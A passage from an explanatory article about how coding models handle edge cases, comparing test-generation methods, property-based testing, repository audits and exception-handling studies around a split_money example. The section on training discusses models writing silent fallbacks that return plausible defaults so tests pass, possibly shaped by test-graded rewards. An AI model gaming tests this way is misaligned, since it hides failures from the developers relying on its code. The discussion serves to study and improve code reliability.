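Unlike the comparison of ten programs, this can work even when no version contains the missing check. It requires someone to list negative totals as a kind of input, which the input's type makes fairly easy.

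### Choosing which questions to ask

A thorough search can produce far more questions than a user wants to answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that as the number of questions grew, the agent's success levelled off and the share that the user could answer fell. Users can also miss the important questions in a long list of trivial ones, and a busy user may accept whatever the model suggests. Some tools therefore limit the number of questions. Spec Kit, for example, allows five.

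The fourth step of SpecLens is a good first filter. If every reasonable answer leads to the same visible behaviour, the model has no need to ask. The next check is whether the user can answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that answerable questions tend to be specific and to concern things the user can observe or do. For `split_money`, this means asking about refunds and people without mentioning how the code divides negative numbers.

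| Possible question | Ask it? |
|---|---|
| Will refunds go through this function as negative totals? | Yes. Someone who knows the shop can answer, and the answer determines whether −10 is a legal input. |
| If there is nobody to pay, should the caller get an error or an empty list? | Yes. The two results differ, and an empty list can hide missing money. |
| Who should get any extra cents? | Perhaps. The amounts are tiny, but they may matter if the same person always benefits. |
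| Should the parts add up to the total? | No. The request already implies it. |
| Should division round down for negative totals? | No. The user may not know, and the question about refunds comes first. |
| What should happen with 2.5 people? | Probably not. Almost any error would do. |

In a larger project, asking these questions about every function would soon become tiresome. One question about the whole system, such as whether amounts of money can ever be negative, could settle the same case in dozens of functions.

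## Finding missing cases in code that is already written

A model can explain a rule correctly and then write a function that breaks it, so the code can be wrong even when the model's questions were answered well. A test can expose the missing case only if it calls the function with an input that triggers the fault and expects the right result. A test of `split_money(10, 3)` doesn't reach the fault in the draft from the first section. A test of `split_money(10, 0)` that expects an empty list reaches the fault, but it passes on the wrong answer and would fail on a corrected version. The methods below differ mainly in where they get their inputs and expected results.

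### An experiment with one fixed tester

Haeri and Ghelichi designed their main experiment to find out what makes model-written tests effective. It has four steps:

1. A model receives a ticket, which is a short plain-language request, and writes the function once. The ticket leaves out some of the rules for edge cases and invalid inputs.
2. A second model, always Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes tests without seeing the code. Only its instructions vary.
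3. Sonnet 4.6 also repairs the code, using the tests that failed.
4. The researchers' hidden tests, which cover more than the written rules, decide whether the function is correct.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three drafts for each of eight tasks. Of the 48 drafts, 30 failed the hidden tests. The failures were all the drafts for five of the tasks: `split_money`, `truncate`, `clamp`, a function that returns one page of a list, and one that reads Roman numerals.

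The tester normally wrote as many tests as the task had rules, so it wrote five for `split_money`. The researchers ran every set of tests on the same 30 faulty drafts:

| What the tester received | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| the ticket | 0 |
| the ticket, with room for twice as many tests | 3 |
| the ticket, and an instruction to list the function's behaviours first | 2 |
| the ticket, and an instruction to include invalid inputs, errors and boundaries | 18 |
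| the ticket, and an instruction to write property-based tests | 28 |
| the ticket and the rules, as one paragraph | 27 |
| the ticket and the rules, as a list with one test for each | 30 |

When given only the ticket, the tester never wrote a test that expected an error, so it could not catch a missing check. Telling it to include edge cases helped most where the case was obvious. The tests written with that instruction caught all six drafts that accepted page 0, three of the six `split_money` drafts, and only two of the six `clamp` drafts that accepted a lower limit above the upper one.

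The paragraph of rules did almost as well as the list, so the content of the rules mattered more than their layout. The three drafts that the tester missed when using the paragraph were all versions of `split_money`. The tester was given the relevant rule but did not write a test that triggered the fault. Asking for one test per rule fixed this.

The result for listing behaviours first is less informative than it looks, because that prompt never mentioned errors or boundaries. We should compare its 2 with the 0 for the plain ticket, not with the 18.

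After one round of repair, all 48 functions were correct with the listed rules, compared with 60% with edge-case prompts and 38% with plain tests. The result with no tests was also 38%. The edge-case tests caught 18 faulty drafts but led to a full repair of only 11. A failing test shows the repairer one wrong result, and the function may have others.

Edge-case prompts also did worse as the model writing the code got stronger. In a run with a third model, the prompts caught 11 of 15 faulty drafts by Haiku, 7 of 15 by Sonnet and 2 of 11 by Claude Opus 4.8. Haeri and Ghelichi attribute the decline to subtler bugs in the stronger models' code. Tests based on the rules caught all 41 faulty drafts.

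### Tests that reject correct code

A tester that rejects everything would catch every faulty draft, so the number caught needs to be reported with the false alarm rate, which is how often tests fail correct code. On three tasks with less obvious rules, the edge-case tests rejected correct code in 33% of checks. Grounded tests, whose expected results come from a stated rule, did so in none of them.

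The difference was larger for eight functions that models rewrote from Python's standard library. A version counted as correct if it behaved like the real library function. Edge-case tests caught 83% of the faulty versions but also rejected correct versions in 68% of checks, because the tester had guessed how the library treats unusual inputs. The grounded tests caught every faulty version and rejected no correct ones. For the version-number functions from `packaging`, the edge-case tests rejected all 16 drafts, including the only two that were correct.

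False alarms do more harm when a model repairs the code automatically. The rules for `format_duration` require "1h" for one hour, but the edge-case tester gave "1h 0m 0s" as the expected output. The model then repaired the code to match that wrong output, and none of the resulting functions was correct.

Mutation testing, a common measure of test quality, can hide this problem. It counts how many small changes to a correct program the tests detect. When Lima and colleagues used it on the Java libraries, the edge-case tests scored slightly higher (95.9%) than the grounded ones (93.9%). This was partly because wrong expectations for `format_duration` made its tests fail on more of the altered programs, but those tests also failed on the unaltered program.

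### How much the experiment proves

The tester that received the validation rules knew more than the others. The ticket left open what should happen with zero recipients, but the rules specified it and the hidden tests checked it. When the researchers removed the rules, detection fell from 30 drafts to 6, so much of the detection depended on a few lines of information. Haeri and Ghelichi reply that nobody doubted that a specification helps, and that their contribution is the size of the benefit over a tester that already knows to try edge cases. That is fair, but it means the experiment measures how much the rules help and provides little evidence about testing technique.

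The researchers also wrote most of the tickets and rules themselves, and chose tickets with gaps. To address this, they added tasks where an outside source sets the rules. For six functions based on published standards or common conventions, such as the formats of internet addresses and book numbers, grounded tests caught every faulty draft and edge-case tests caught 32%. For seven functions from two machine-learning and language libraries, grounded tests caught 90% and edge-case tests caught 40%. The researchers still wrote the tickets for these added tasks and decided what to leave out.

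The share of faulty drafts varied greatly with the kind of task:

| Tasks | Drafts with a bug |
|---|---|
| eight main tasks | 62% |
| four held-out tasks | 100% |
| six further tasks | 78% |
| six tasks based on outside standards | 85% |
| eight standard-library functions | 47% |
| seven functions from two other libraries | 36% |
| 24 HumanEval problems | 6% |

These rates depend as much on the tickets as on the models. In a first version of the standard-library tasks, the tickets named the library function, and the models reproduced it almost perfectly. On HumanEval problems, which come with full descriptions and examples, the edge-case tests caught 14 of the 22 faulty drafts and the grounded tests caught 13, so the advantage disappeared when the request had few gaps.

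Haeri and Ghelichi held out four tasks to check their result. On these, 61% of the functions were correct after repair with grounded tests, and 25% with edge-case tests. The grounded tests caught only 9 of the 12 faulty drafts. One of the tasks was `chunk`, which splits a list into pieces of a given size. A rule required an error for sizes below 1, but the tester tried 0, where Python raises an error anyway, and so missed the fault at −1. A version of `split_money` with no check on n would also pass a test of n = 0.

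The figure of 18 for edge-case prompts is also unstable. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test on the same drafts through a different service, and Sonnet 4.6 caught all 30 with edge-case prompts alone. They don't explain the difference. Across six testers on that service, edge-case prompts caught between 50% and 100% of the faulty drafts, while every tester caught at least 93% with the rules. Even with the rules, the two smallest models raised false alarms on 44% and 67% of correct drafts. Consistency and fewer false alarms from capable testers are therefore stronger reasons to use the rules than the gap between 18 and 30.

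None of the experiments gave the rules to the model that wrote the code. Anyone who had written the rules would normally include them in the request, which might have prevented many of the 30 faults. The tests would still be useful, because a model can ignore a rule it has read, but the study doesn't show how often they would find a fault.

### Rules that the model writes for itself

A developer might ask the model to supply the rules. Haeri and Ghelichi had Sonnet 4.6 draft as many rules from the tickets as were in their own lists, then write one test for each.

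When the model was simply asked for rules, the tests caught 47% of the faulty drafts. They caught every draft that accepted page 0 but none of the faulty Roman-numeral or `clamp` functions, because the model's rules mostly restated the ticket. On the same service, Sonnet had caught all 30 faulty drafts with no rules, just an instruction to include edge cases. So a list of ordinary rules can make testing worse, presumably because each rule uses up a test.

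Next, the researchers asked the model to prioritize errors and boundaries. Detection rose to 100%, but the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 33%. For example, one test required Roman numerals to be in capitals, so it rejected a function that correctly read "iv" as 4. Chen and colleagues had likewise found that models choose revealing test inputs but often get the expected results wrong. A developer can therefore use the model's inputs while treating its expected results as proposals.

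It also helps to keep the code out of the tester's prompt. Edge-case tests caught 7 of 24 faulty drafts when the tester couldn't see the code, but none when it could, because the tester treated the code's behavior as the intended behavior. Grounded tests caught all 24 either way. This matters because pasting in a function is an obvious way to ask for tests.

Asking for more tests helps much less. On the tasks based on outside standards, one set of edge-case tests caught 9 of 29 faulty drafts, two sets together caught 15, and eight sets still caught 15. Every set contained much the same inputs.

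### Property-based tests

An ordinary test gives one input and its expected result. A property-based test gives a general statement, the property, and a description of the inputs it should hold for. A library then generates many such inputs and looks for one that breaks the statement. Here is a property-based test for `split_money`, using Hypothesis, the usual Python library for this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

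@given(st.integers(0, 10_000), st.integers(1, 100))
def test_parts(total_cents, n):
    parts = split_money(total_cents, n)
    assert len(parts) == n                # one part per person
    assert sum(parts) == total_cents      # no cents lost
    assert max(parts) - min(parts) <= 1   # nearly equal
```

The person writing this test doesn't have to work out the correct answer for any particular input. But the test can find only faults that occur on the inputs it generates. The second line generates only legal totals and at least one recipient, so the faulty draft passes however long the test runs.

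Within that range, the chance of finding a fault depends on how many inputs trigger it. Suppose a fault appears only when n is 0, and the test draws n evenly from the 2,001 integers from −1000 to 1000. The chance that 100 draws include zero is 1 − (2000/2001)^100, or about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 6,000 draws.

If both limits of `clamp` are drawn uniformly from the same range, the lower limit exceeds the upper one in almost half of all draws. A run of ten draws therefore misses the fault only about once in a thousand times.

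| When the fault appears | Share of draws that trigger it | Chance of finding it in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| n is 0 | 1 in 2,001 | about 5% |
| n is 0 and a second input is 1 | 1 in about 4 million | about 0.0025% |
| n is below 1 | about half | almost certain |
| the lower limit exceeds the upper | about half | almost certain |

Real tools are more likely to try zero than this calculation suggests, because they tend to favour small and boundary values instead of drawing evenly from the whole range. The calculation still helps to explain the 28 out of 30 in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment. Several of the faults there cover wide ranges that random inputs reach quickly, such as every negative total or every page number below 1.

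The expected results were again the weak point. Two of the 15 sets of property-based tests rejected the correct Roman-numeral function because it accepted "IIII". The tester had made up a rule against that spelling, but the real rules forbade only invalid characters.

In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) compared property-based tests with ordinary example tests on known bugs. They ran the extended HumanEval+ tests on the 164 reference solutions from the original HumanEval benchmark, and 21 failed. They dropped five of these because the task description was ambiguous, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test for the other 16.

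Each kind caught 11 of the 16 faulty solutions. Nine were the same, so the two kinds together caught 13. The differences came mostly from the choice of inputs:

- The property-based tests for a Fibonacci function went up to n = 100, where the solution became too slow to finish. The example tests stopped at 35.
- Another function returns one of two values depending on whether n is prime, and gives the wrong one when n is zero or negative. The example tests tried 0, −1 and −7. The property-based tests started at 1 and could never have found the fault.
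- Both kinds missed a fault that appears when one input is 0 and the other is 1, which is the second row of the table above.

Each kind of test caught two problems that the other missed, so the study gives no reason to prefer either. The results suggest using both, and checking the input range of any generated property-based test before trusting it.

Tanaka and colleagues also removed wrong tests by hand before counting. They discarded 7 of 146 property-based tests (about 5%) and 48 of 468 example tests (about 10%). At least one example test was wrong for 12 of the 16 functions, and at least one property-based test was wrong for 5. A developer who ran the tests as generated would have had to find and remove the wrong ones. Every function in the study was faulty, so the results can't show how often the tests would reject correct code.

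### Dividing the inputs into regions

Random inputs can miss a narrow case. One alternative is to divide all possible inputs into regions where the function should behave the same way, then test at least one input from each. The division can follow either the code or the specification, and this choice matters a great deal for finding omissions.

*Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that derives test cases from the code. A language model translates the program into a formal language, and a reasoning engine works out every combination of conditions that leads to a different behaviour. In the paper's example, a discount function gives premium customers 20% off orders above 100 and 10% off smaller ones. Standard customers get 10% off orders above 100 and no discount on smaller ones. The engine finds these four cases and picks a sample input for each, such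 as a standard customer with an order of 101. Another program then turns the inputs into tests.

Unlike random testing, this method cannot skip a branch, however narrow. But the expected results come from the code itself, so the tests pass even when the code is wrong, and a person has to read them to notice a wrong result. The method also creates no region for a check that is missing. Without a check for negative orders, an order of −50 falls in the same region as an order of 50, and a reader of the output gets no sign that it needs different treatment.

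The `split_money` draft would show both effects. Its `if n <= 0` check creates a region where the function returns an empty list, so the generated test would expect an empty list. No condition in the draft separates negative totals from positive ones, so the refund case would not stand out.

The engine can find a missing check if someone also states a property for it to prove. In one example, a function adds up what several parties owe each other, and one requirement, which came from outside the code, is that this must never increase anyone's exposure. The engine searched for an input that broke the requirement and found a trade with a negative amount, which the function should have rejected.

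Lin and colleagues also measured how well language models find edge cases by reading code. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions about 50 simulated systems and identified on average about 60% of the edge cases on the answer key. Imandra, which makes the tool, used the tool's output as the key, so the tool's perfect score can't be meaningfully compared with the models' scores. The key also contains only cases that the code distinguishes.

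A division that follows the specification can include cases the code ignores. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, built such a method, called TRAILS:

1. A model reads the specification and lists different kinds of input, with the conditions for each.
2. It writes inputs of each kind, and the method runs the code on them.
3. The model sees each input and output next to the specification, without the code, and judges whether the output is right.
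4. If too few outputs are right (80% worked best as the threshold), the method labels the code faulty.

Scores here are the correlation between a method's verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With three mid-sized open models, TRAILS scored 0.51 to 0.66 on one set of programming problems. The same models scored 0.46 to 0.61 when they only read the code and reasoned about it. On a harder set, the ranges were 0.25 to 0.43 with TRAILS and 0.19 to 0.33 without it. TRAILS was an improvement, but its verdicts were still far from reliable.

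TRAILS can miss bugs that cause runtime exceptions. If an input crashes the code, the method has no way to distinguish a bug in the code from an invalid input, so it tries to repair the input and eventually discards it. In one case, the model correctly listed the situation where a number x is larger than y, but the code crashed on every such input, so the method discarded them all and the remaining inputs passed. A version of `split_money` that divides by zero at n = 0 could be missed in the same way, while the draft that returns an empty list would at least reach the judge.

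Some tools choose tests by coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests run. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (Lalan, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) starts from fixed rules about boundary values and kinds of input, then has a model improve the tests step by step. On HumanEval, the fixed rules alone were sufficient in about 62% of cases, which suggests that a simple checklist of values is often enough.

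But coverage can't measure omissions, because a missing check has no lines to run. Together, `split_money(10, 3)` and `split_money(10, 0)` run every line of the faulty draft, but neither tests a negative total. In Haeri and Ghelichi's standard-library test, a tester told to maximise coverage caught 37% of the faulty functions, less than half as many as it caught with the edge-case prompt.

### Auditing a whole repository

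These methods all start from a function that somebody has chosen to examine. In a large project, an agent can instead read the whole repository and report whatever looks wrong. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. It collected 2,457 bugs already present in the code that the maintainers fixed in the next 18 months. Ten models then searched the old code.

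Two of the agents, when given a whole project in one session, each reported fewer than 100 bugs across all 20 projects and found under 1% of the listed bugs. The researchers therefore divided the files into 740 groups and gave each group its own session, along with a description of the project. The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, then found 20.8% of the listed bugs. It cost $1,185 and produced 8,285 findings, about 400 per project. Precision, the share of findings that matched a listed bug, was at most 8.1% for every model.

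Most of the unmatched findings still seem to be real. A panel of models tried to demonstrate each of 900 sampled findings on the code and confirmed about 85% of those on which it reached a verdict. The rate ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the researchers separately graded 180 of the findings and was unsure about 43. Where both the researcher and the panel reached a verdict, they agreed on 93% of findings. However, the researcher confirmed only 103 of the 147 findings that the panel had confirmed, so 85% may be somewhat high.

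Paina and colleagues sorted all the bugs into 33 types, and four of these correspond closely to the four faults in the first section:

| Type of bug | Share of agents' findings | Share of maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| legal boundary value not handled | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| invalid input not rejected | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| no branch for a supported kind of input | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| error hidden or wrongly labelled | 2.6% | 1.7% |

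These four types make up more than a third of both columns, so missing cases are a large part of what goes wrong in real projects. Agents focused proportionally more on boundary values, while maintainers focused more on supported kinds of input that the code had no branch for. This may be partly because a reader can spot a division by an empty list's length from the code alone, whereas users tend to discover a missing input format when they try it. But the agents had a description of each project's supported inputs, so lack of information can't be the whole reason.

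In absolute numbers, agents reported about 400 missing branches in an average run, close to the 439 that maintainers fixed. So agents do notice missing branches, though probably not the same ones that users run into.

An audit also gives different results each time. With two of the models, a repeat run reported only about 60% of the same findings. Combining five runs of one model raised the share of listed bugs it found from 16% to 27%, but made the list of findings even longer.

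A property-based testing agent found under 1% of the listed bugs in the Python projects. This does not necessarily contradict the 28 out of 30 above, because the agent reported at most 180 findings across ten projects and is very unlikely to have tested most of their functions. Even a good method finds little if it isn't run on the right function, and an audit is more useful for choosing where to look than for deciding whether one function is complete.

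### Tests for `split_money`

For a single function with written rules, the tests follow directly from the table of rules in the earlier section:

```python
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("total_cents, n, expected", [
    (10, 3, [4, 3, 3]),    # extra cent goes first
    (10, 1, [10]),         # smallest legal n
    (0, 3, [0, 0, 0]),     # smallest legal total
    (2, 3, [1, 1, 0]),     # fewer cents than people
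])
def test_valid(total_cents, n, expected):
    assert split_money(total_cents, n) == expected

@pytest.mark.parametrize("total_cents, n", [
    (10, 0), (10, -2),     # n below 1
    (-1, 3), (-10, 3),     # total below 0
])
def test_invalid(total_cents, n):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        split_money(total_cents, n)
```

The faulty draft passes the first four tests and fails the last four. Testing both 0 and −2 avoids the mistake in the `chunk` example, and the tests at the smallest legal values would catch a check that is too strict. There is no test for 2.5 people because the rules don't specify a result for that case, so any expected result would be a guess.

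The other methods would each leave something out:

| Method | What it could find in the draft | What it would miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| plain example tests | nothing | both missing errors |
| tests from an edge-case prompt | the empty list, and perhaps the negative total | a tester may guess that an empty list is right |
| property-based test on legal inputs | nothing | both missing errors |
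| property-based test on all whole numbers, requiring the parts to add up | the empty list | the refund, whose parts do add up |
| regions taken from the code | the empty list, if a person reads the result | the negative total, which has no branch of its own |
| kinds of input taken from the request | both, if the model lists them | the right result, which the request doesn't give |
| whole-repository audit | code elsewhere that passes in a refund | perhaps the whole function, in any one run |
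| one test per rule | both missing errors | anything without a rule |

The property-based test on legal inputs is still worth adding to the eight tests above, because it takes a few lines and would catch an arithmetic mistake at a total that nobody thought to try.

The last row of the table affects refunds. If the shop sends refunds through `split_money`, rule 8 is wrong and both tests of negative totals are false alarms. A model repairing the code to pass those two tests would block every refund, and all eight tests would pass.

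## Deciding what the function should do in each case

Once somebody has noticed that a bill can have no payers, they still have to decide whether the function should stop with an error, return something or repair the input. Tests can enforce that decision only after somebody has made it. If nobody does, the code the model generates determines what happens, and that behavior may not be recorded anywhere else.

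### The options

A function can respond to a problem case in six main ways:

| Handling | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| raise a specific error | the function can't give a true answer and the caller needs to know | the program stops if no caller catches it |
| return a documented value | "nothing there" is a real and common answer, as in a search | callers may forget to check for it |
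| correct the input | the caller can have meant only one thing, as with stray spaces around a number | a wrong guess hides the mistake |
| retry | the failure may go away by itself, as with a dropped connection | the function may do something twice |
| let the error pass to the caller | the failing operation already raises a clear error | the message may mean little to the caller |
| make the bad input impossible to construct | many functions rely on the same guarantee | existing callers have to change |

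Returning a value to signal a special case is safe only if callers can't mistake it for an ordinary result. Python's `find` method, which searches for one string inside another, returns -1 when there is no match. But -1 is also a valid index in Python, referring to the last character, so a caller who forgets to check will read the wrong character and carry on. The `index` method does the same search but raises a `ValueError` when there is no match.

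Retrying makes sense only if the next attempt can turn out differently and repeating the operation is harmless. If a payment request times out, the payment may already have gone through, and a second request could charge the customer twice.

Letting an exception propagate to the caller takes no code and is often the right choice. A check at the top of the function is better when the function would otherwise fail halfway, for instance after paying two of three people.

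The last option is to prevent the case from occurring. In *The Coming Loop* (2026), Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, recommends this for stored data and core infrastructure. He would rather have code that can't write a malformed record than code that copes with every malformed record it reads. The program still needs a check, but only in the one place where the data enters.

### Three cases in `split_money`

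Here is what each option would mean for the three doubtful inputs:

| Handling | No recipients, `(10, 0)` | Negative total, `(-10, 3)` | Fractional recipients, `(10, 2.5)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| raise a specific error | `ValueError` | `ValueError` | `TypeError` with a clear message |
| return a documented value | an empty list, with ten cents unassigned | no obvious value | no obvious value |
| correct the input | use 1, and bill someone who doesn't exist | use 10, and charge people instead of refunding them | use 2 or 3, which is a guess |
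| retry | same result | same result | same result |
| let the error pass | `ZeroDivisionError`, but no error at -2 | there is no error to pass | `TypeError` about a "float" |
| make it impossible | take a list of people, though it may be empty | write a separate function for refunds | take a list of people |

When there are no recipients, raising a `ValueError` is the best choice in most programs, because no list of payments can account for the ten cents. An empty list would be correct for `split_money(0, 0)`, since there is no money to split, but treating that case separately would complicate the rule for little benefit.

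The function could take a list of people instead of the number `n`. A list can't have -2 or 2.5 entries, so only the empty list would still need a check. The function could also return each person's name with their share, which would make it harder to pay the wrong person.

What the function should do with a negative total depends on how the shop handles refunds. If refunds go through other code, the function should raise an error. If they go through this function, a negative total is valid and needs a correct result. The function could split the positive amount and change the signs, which turns -10 into `[-4, -3, -3]` and reverses the original `[4, 3, 3]`. But partial refunds would still go wrong. Two refunds of 5 cents would each be split into 2, 2 and 1, so the second person would get back 4 cents after paying 3. A separate refund function that looks up what each person paid would avoid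 this.

If the number of recipients is 2.5, Python's own `TypeError` is good enough. The function could safely convert 2.0 to 2, since the caller can only have meant 2, but it could not safely round 2.5.

A fractional total is more dangerous, because it causes no error. With a total of 10.5 cents and three people, the draft's arithmetic gives `[4.0, 4.0, 3.0]`, which adds up to 11. The specification makes no promise for such inputs, so this breaks no rule, but a check costs two lines and the failure would otherwise be silent. With refunds handled elsewhere, the function becomes:

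```python
def split_money(total_cents, n):
    if not isinstance(total_cents, int):
        raise TypeError("total_cents must be a whole number")
    if total_cents < 0:
        raise ValueError("total_cents must not be negative")
    if n < 1:
        raise ValueError("n must be at least 1")
    share, extra = divmod(total_cents, n)
    # the first `extra` people pay one cent more
    return [share + 1 if person < extra else share for person in range(n)]
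```

There is no separate check for a fractional `n`, because `range` already rejects it.

### Code that catches too much

Programmers who use coding agents complain not only of missing checks but also of the opposite fault, which is code that catches errors it should let through. Suppose a shop's program looks up a price before splitting the bill:

```python
def get_price_cents(db, item):
    try:
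        return db.read_price(item)
    except Exception as err:
        log.warning("could not read price, using 0: %s", err)
        return 0
```

If the database connection drops, the handler returns a price of 0. The caller can't distinguish this from a real price of 0, so the handler is a silent fallback, even though it logs a warning. The error is even harder to find after the next step, because a total of zero is legal, so `split_money` correctly returns a list of zeros and no check inside it could catch the mistake.

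The handler is also too broad. `Exception` covers nearly every error in Python. If the programmer had misspelled `read_price`, the handler would catch the resulting `AttributeError`, every item would be free, and the program would keep running. A better version would have no handler, or would catch only the connection error and raise an error that names the item.

Broad handlers are appropriate at the outer edge of a program. For example, a web server can reasonably catch any error from one request so that other users aren't affected, record it in full, and show the user who made the request an error page saying that it failed.

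Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in a widely shared post that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely. He called exceptions a normal part of development. A second post mocked the code an agent wrote to divide two numbers, and several replies quoted its line "Division succeeded without known trauma".

According to Ronacher, a model that sees a failure in one place adds a defence there without investigating what caused the bad value. When agents run in a loop with little supervision, each round can add another small defence, so the program looks sturdier but becomes harder to understand. He writes that models still try to handle an error even after a programmer has made it impossible. He also thinks that hands-off agents were producing worse code in June 2026 than agents had the previous autumn. This is one experienced programmer's judgement,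 and he offers no counts.

### Whether training is the cause

The usual explanation is reinforcement learning with tests as the grader. A crash nearly always fails a test, whereas a wrong value fails only if a test checks it. So when an operation might fail during a test, catching the error and returning a plausible default can improve the chance of a reward. In the price example, a test that checks only whether the shop's page loads would pass with the handler and fail without it.

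The same rewards could therefore both discourage checks on invalid inputs and encourage silent fallbacks. This is an inference from how such training works. Karpathy also suspects reinforcement learning, but he writes in the same post that he doesn't know what the labs are doing.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly, for example by counting silent fallbacks in a model's code before and after such training. In a related experiment, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix bugs and write tests for its own fixes, as described in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*. They scored each test by running it on deliberately broken versions of the fix. A test earned credit if one of its stated expectations failed, but not if the program merely crashed. When crashes also earned credit, the agent's first attempts fixed 39.6% of the bugs instead of 43.0%, and the share of correct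 fixes among those its tests accepted fell from 41.7% to 33.0%. So the way a reward treats crashes can change what a model learns, though this experiment was about tests and did not count handlers.

The available counts of generated code don't show how common the fault is. Li and colleagues found that models and people wrote handlers about equally often, but they tested smaller, older models than the ones Karpathy was complaining about. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), who work for Sonar, the maker of SonarQube, ran SonarQube on five models' solutions to 4,442 Java tasks. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. They discuss poor error handling as one of five common themes, but their overall counts combine it with every other kind of issue. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the most tests but had the most issues per passing task, largely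 because it wrote about three times as much code as the smallest model.

Human code offers another possible source for the habit. de Pádua and Shang (2017), in *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*, analysed 9,446 handlers in 16 open-source Java and C# projects. For each fault, they worked out the share of handlers affected in each project. Five faults had a median above 20%:

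| Fault in the handler | Median share of handlers |
|---|---|
| doesn't catch every exception that could occur | 40.8% |
| catches a generic type such as `Exception` | 31.9% |
| can't match any exception that could occur | 28.0% |
| treats several more specific exceptions alike | 24.6% |
| replaces the original exception with a new one | 22.3% |

The top row may overstate the problem, because a programmer can deliberately leave an exception out of a handler so that it reaches the caller. Empty handlers, which hide an error completely, were rare.

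Generic handlers were much more common in C# (a median of 74.3%) than in Java (17.6%). Java, unlike C#, requires programmers to catch or declare certain exceptions, and its editing tools suggest the specific type. The public code used to train models therefore contains many generic handlers, which models could be partly imitating. Nobody has counted these faults the same way in recent generated code, so we can't tell whether models produce them more often than people do.

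### Handling written from documentation

Several research tools try to write better handling automatically. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *From Misuse to Mastery*, began by giving ChatGPT 92 Java tasks. Two of the researchers read each program and put it in one of four groups. They then repeated the exercise with increasingly detailed instructions:

| Instruction | Incomplete handling | Wrong handling | Too much try-catch | Good |
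|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| pay attention to potential exceptions | 35 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| pay attention to a named exception | 4 | 0 | 41 | 47 |
| check a stated condition, otherwise throw the named exception | 3 | 0 | 0 | 89 |

A general warning reduced one fault and seemed to increase two others. Part of that increase may come from the labelling, because a program with several faults was counted only in the first group that applied. Some of the 81 programs with incomplete handling may also have overused try-catch, but that fault would be counted only after the model fixed the incomplete handling.

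In the last two rows, ChatGPT often wrapped the code in an exception handler when the prompt named only the exception, but wrote an `if` check when the prompt also gave the condition, such as an index beyond the end of the list. This supports writing each rule as a condition and a result.

The figure of 81 out of 92 also depends on what the researchers counted as a fault. Their main example is a function that swaps two elements of a list without checking the positions. If a position is invalid, Java's own list code already raises the documented exception, and the function lets it pass to the caller. That is a legitimate choice, and the improved version raises the same exception from an `if` statement.

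Writing such detailed prompts by hand would take too long, so Ren and colleagues automated them. They extracted 19,057 exceptions and their conditions from the official Java documentation, covering 11,477 library functions. Their system then works in a loop:

1. ChatGPT writes the program and lists the library functions it used.
2. The system looks up the exceptions for those functions and asks ChatGPT, one exception at a time, whether the program handles it.
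3. For each one that it doesn't handle, the system tells ChatGPT to check the condition and otherwise throw the exception.
4. The system repeats the questions until no unhandled exception remains.

Of 3,079 tasks, 58% took two rounds, 90% took ten or fewer, and one took 28. Some tasks take many rounds because a rewrite can introduce new library calls, which have their own exceptions.

In a sample of 384 programs, the researchers judged the handling good in 56 of ChatGPT's originals and 380 of the improved versions. They were looking for the practice that the prompts had asked for, so their count mainly shows that ChatGPT followed instructions. An automatic test generator found 31 bugs in the originals and 13 in the improved versions, which is a much smaller difference but better evidence that the programs became more reliable.

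In a trial with 12 developers, those who received the improved code as a reference completed 75% of six tasks correctly, compared with 46% for those who received ChatGPT's ordinary code and 29% for those who had no reference code. Each group had only four people, and correctness again included good exception handling. The method also can't find exceptions that the documentation leaves out. For example, Java's text-splitting function fails when its input is missing, but the documentation didn't mention this.

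### Handlers modelled on other projects

Documentation describes when a library function fails, but not what a particular program should do about it. Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CATCHALL*, looked for that in existing code. Their tool receives a piece of Java code and writes a handler for it:

1. In advance, it collects handlers from open-source Android projects and records which exceptions programmers caught around each library function.
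2. It follows the function calls from the new code through the rest of its project, because an error can start several calls away.
3. A language model chooses the most likely exception from those recorded for the functions involved.
4. The tool finds the 20 most similar handlers in other projects, and the model summarises them as a general pattern.
5. The model fills in the pattern with names and values from the project at hand.

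Tao and colleagues took 120,000 handlers from 3,200 projects and kept 1,000 for testing. A further 100 cases from four projects had unit tests that could trigger the exception. The results with GPT-4o were:

| Method | Passes the unit tests | Chooses the right exception | Matches the developer's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain prompt | 13% | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| documentation prompts (Ren and colleagues) | 9% | 41.1% | 18.2% |
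| RepoCoder, a general tool that retrieves related code from the project | 25% | 40.2% | 48.0% |
| CatchAll | 29% | 53.6% | 60.1% |

The last column compares sets of actions, such as logging, retrying or returning a value. If the developer logged the error and returned a default value, a handler that only logs the error scores one half.

CatchAll did best on every measure, but it still failed 71 of the 100 executable cases. It passed four more of these cases than RepoCoder, a difference that could be chance. The record of exceptions seems to matter most, since the pass rate fell to 9% without it, but only to 23% without the call traces and 21% without the patterns.

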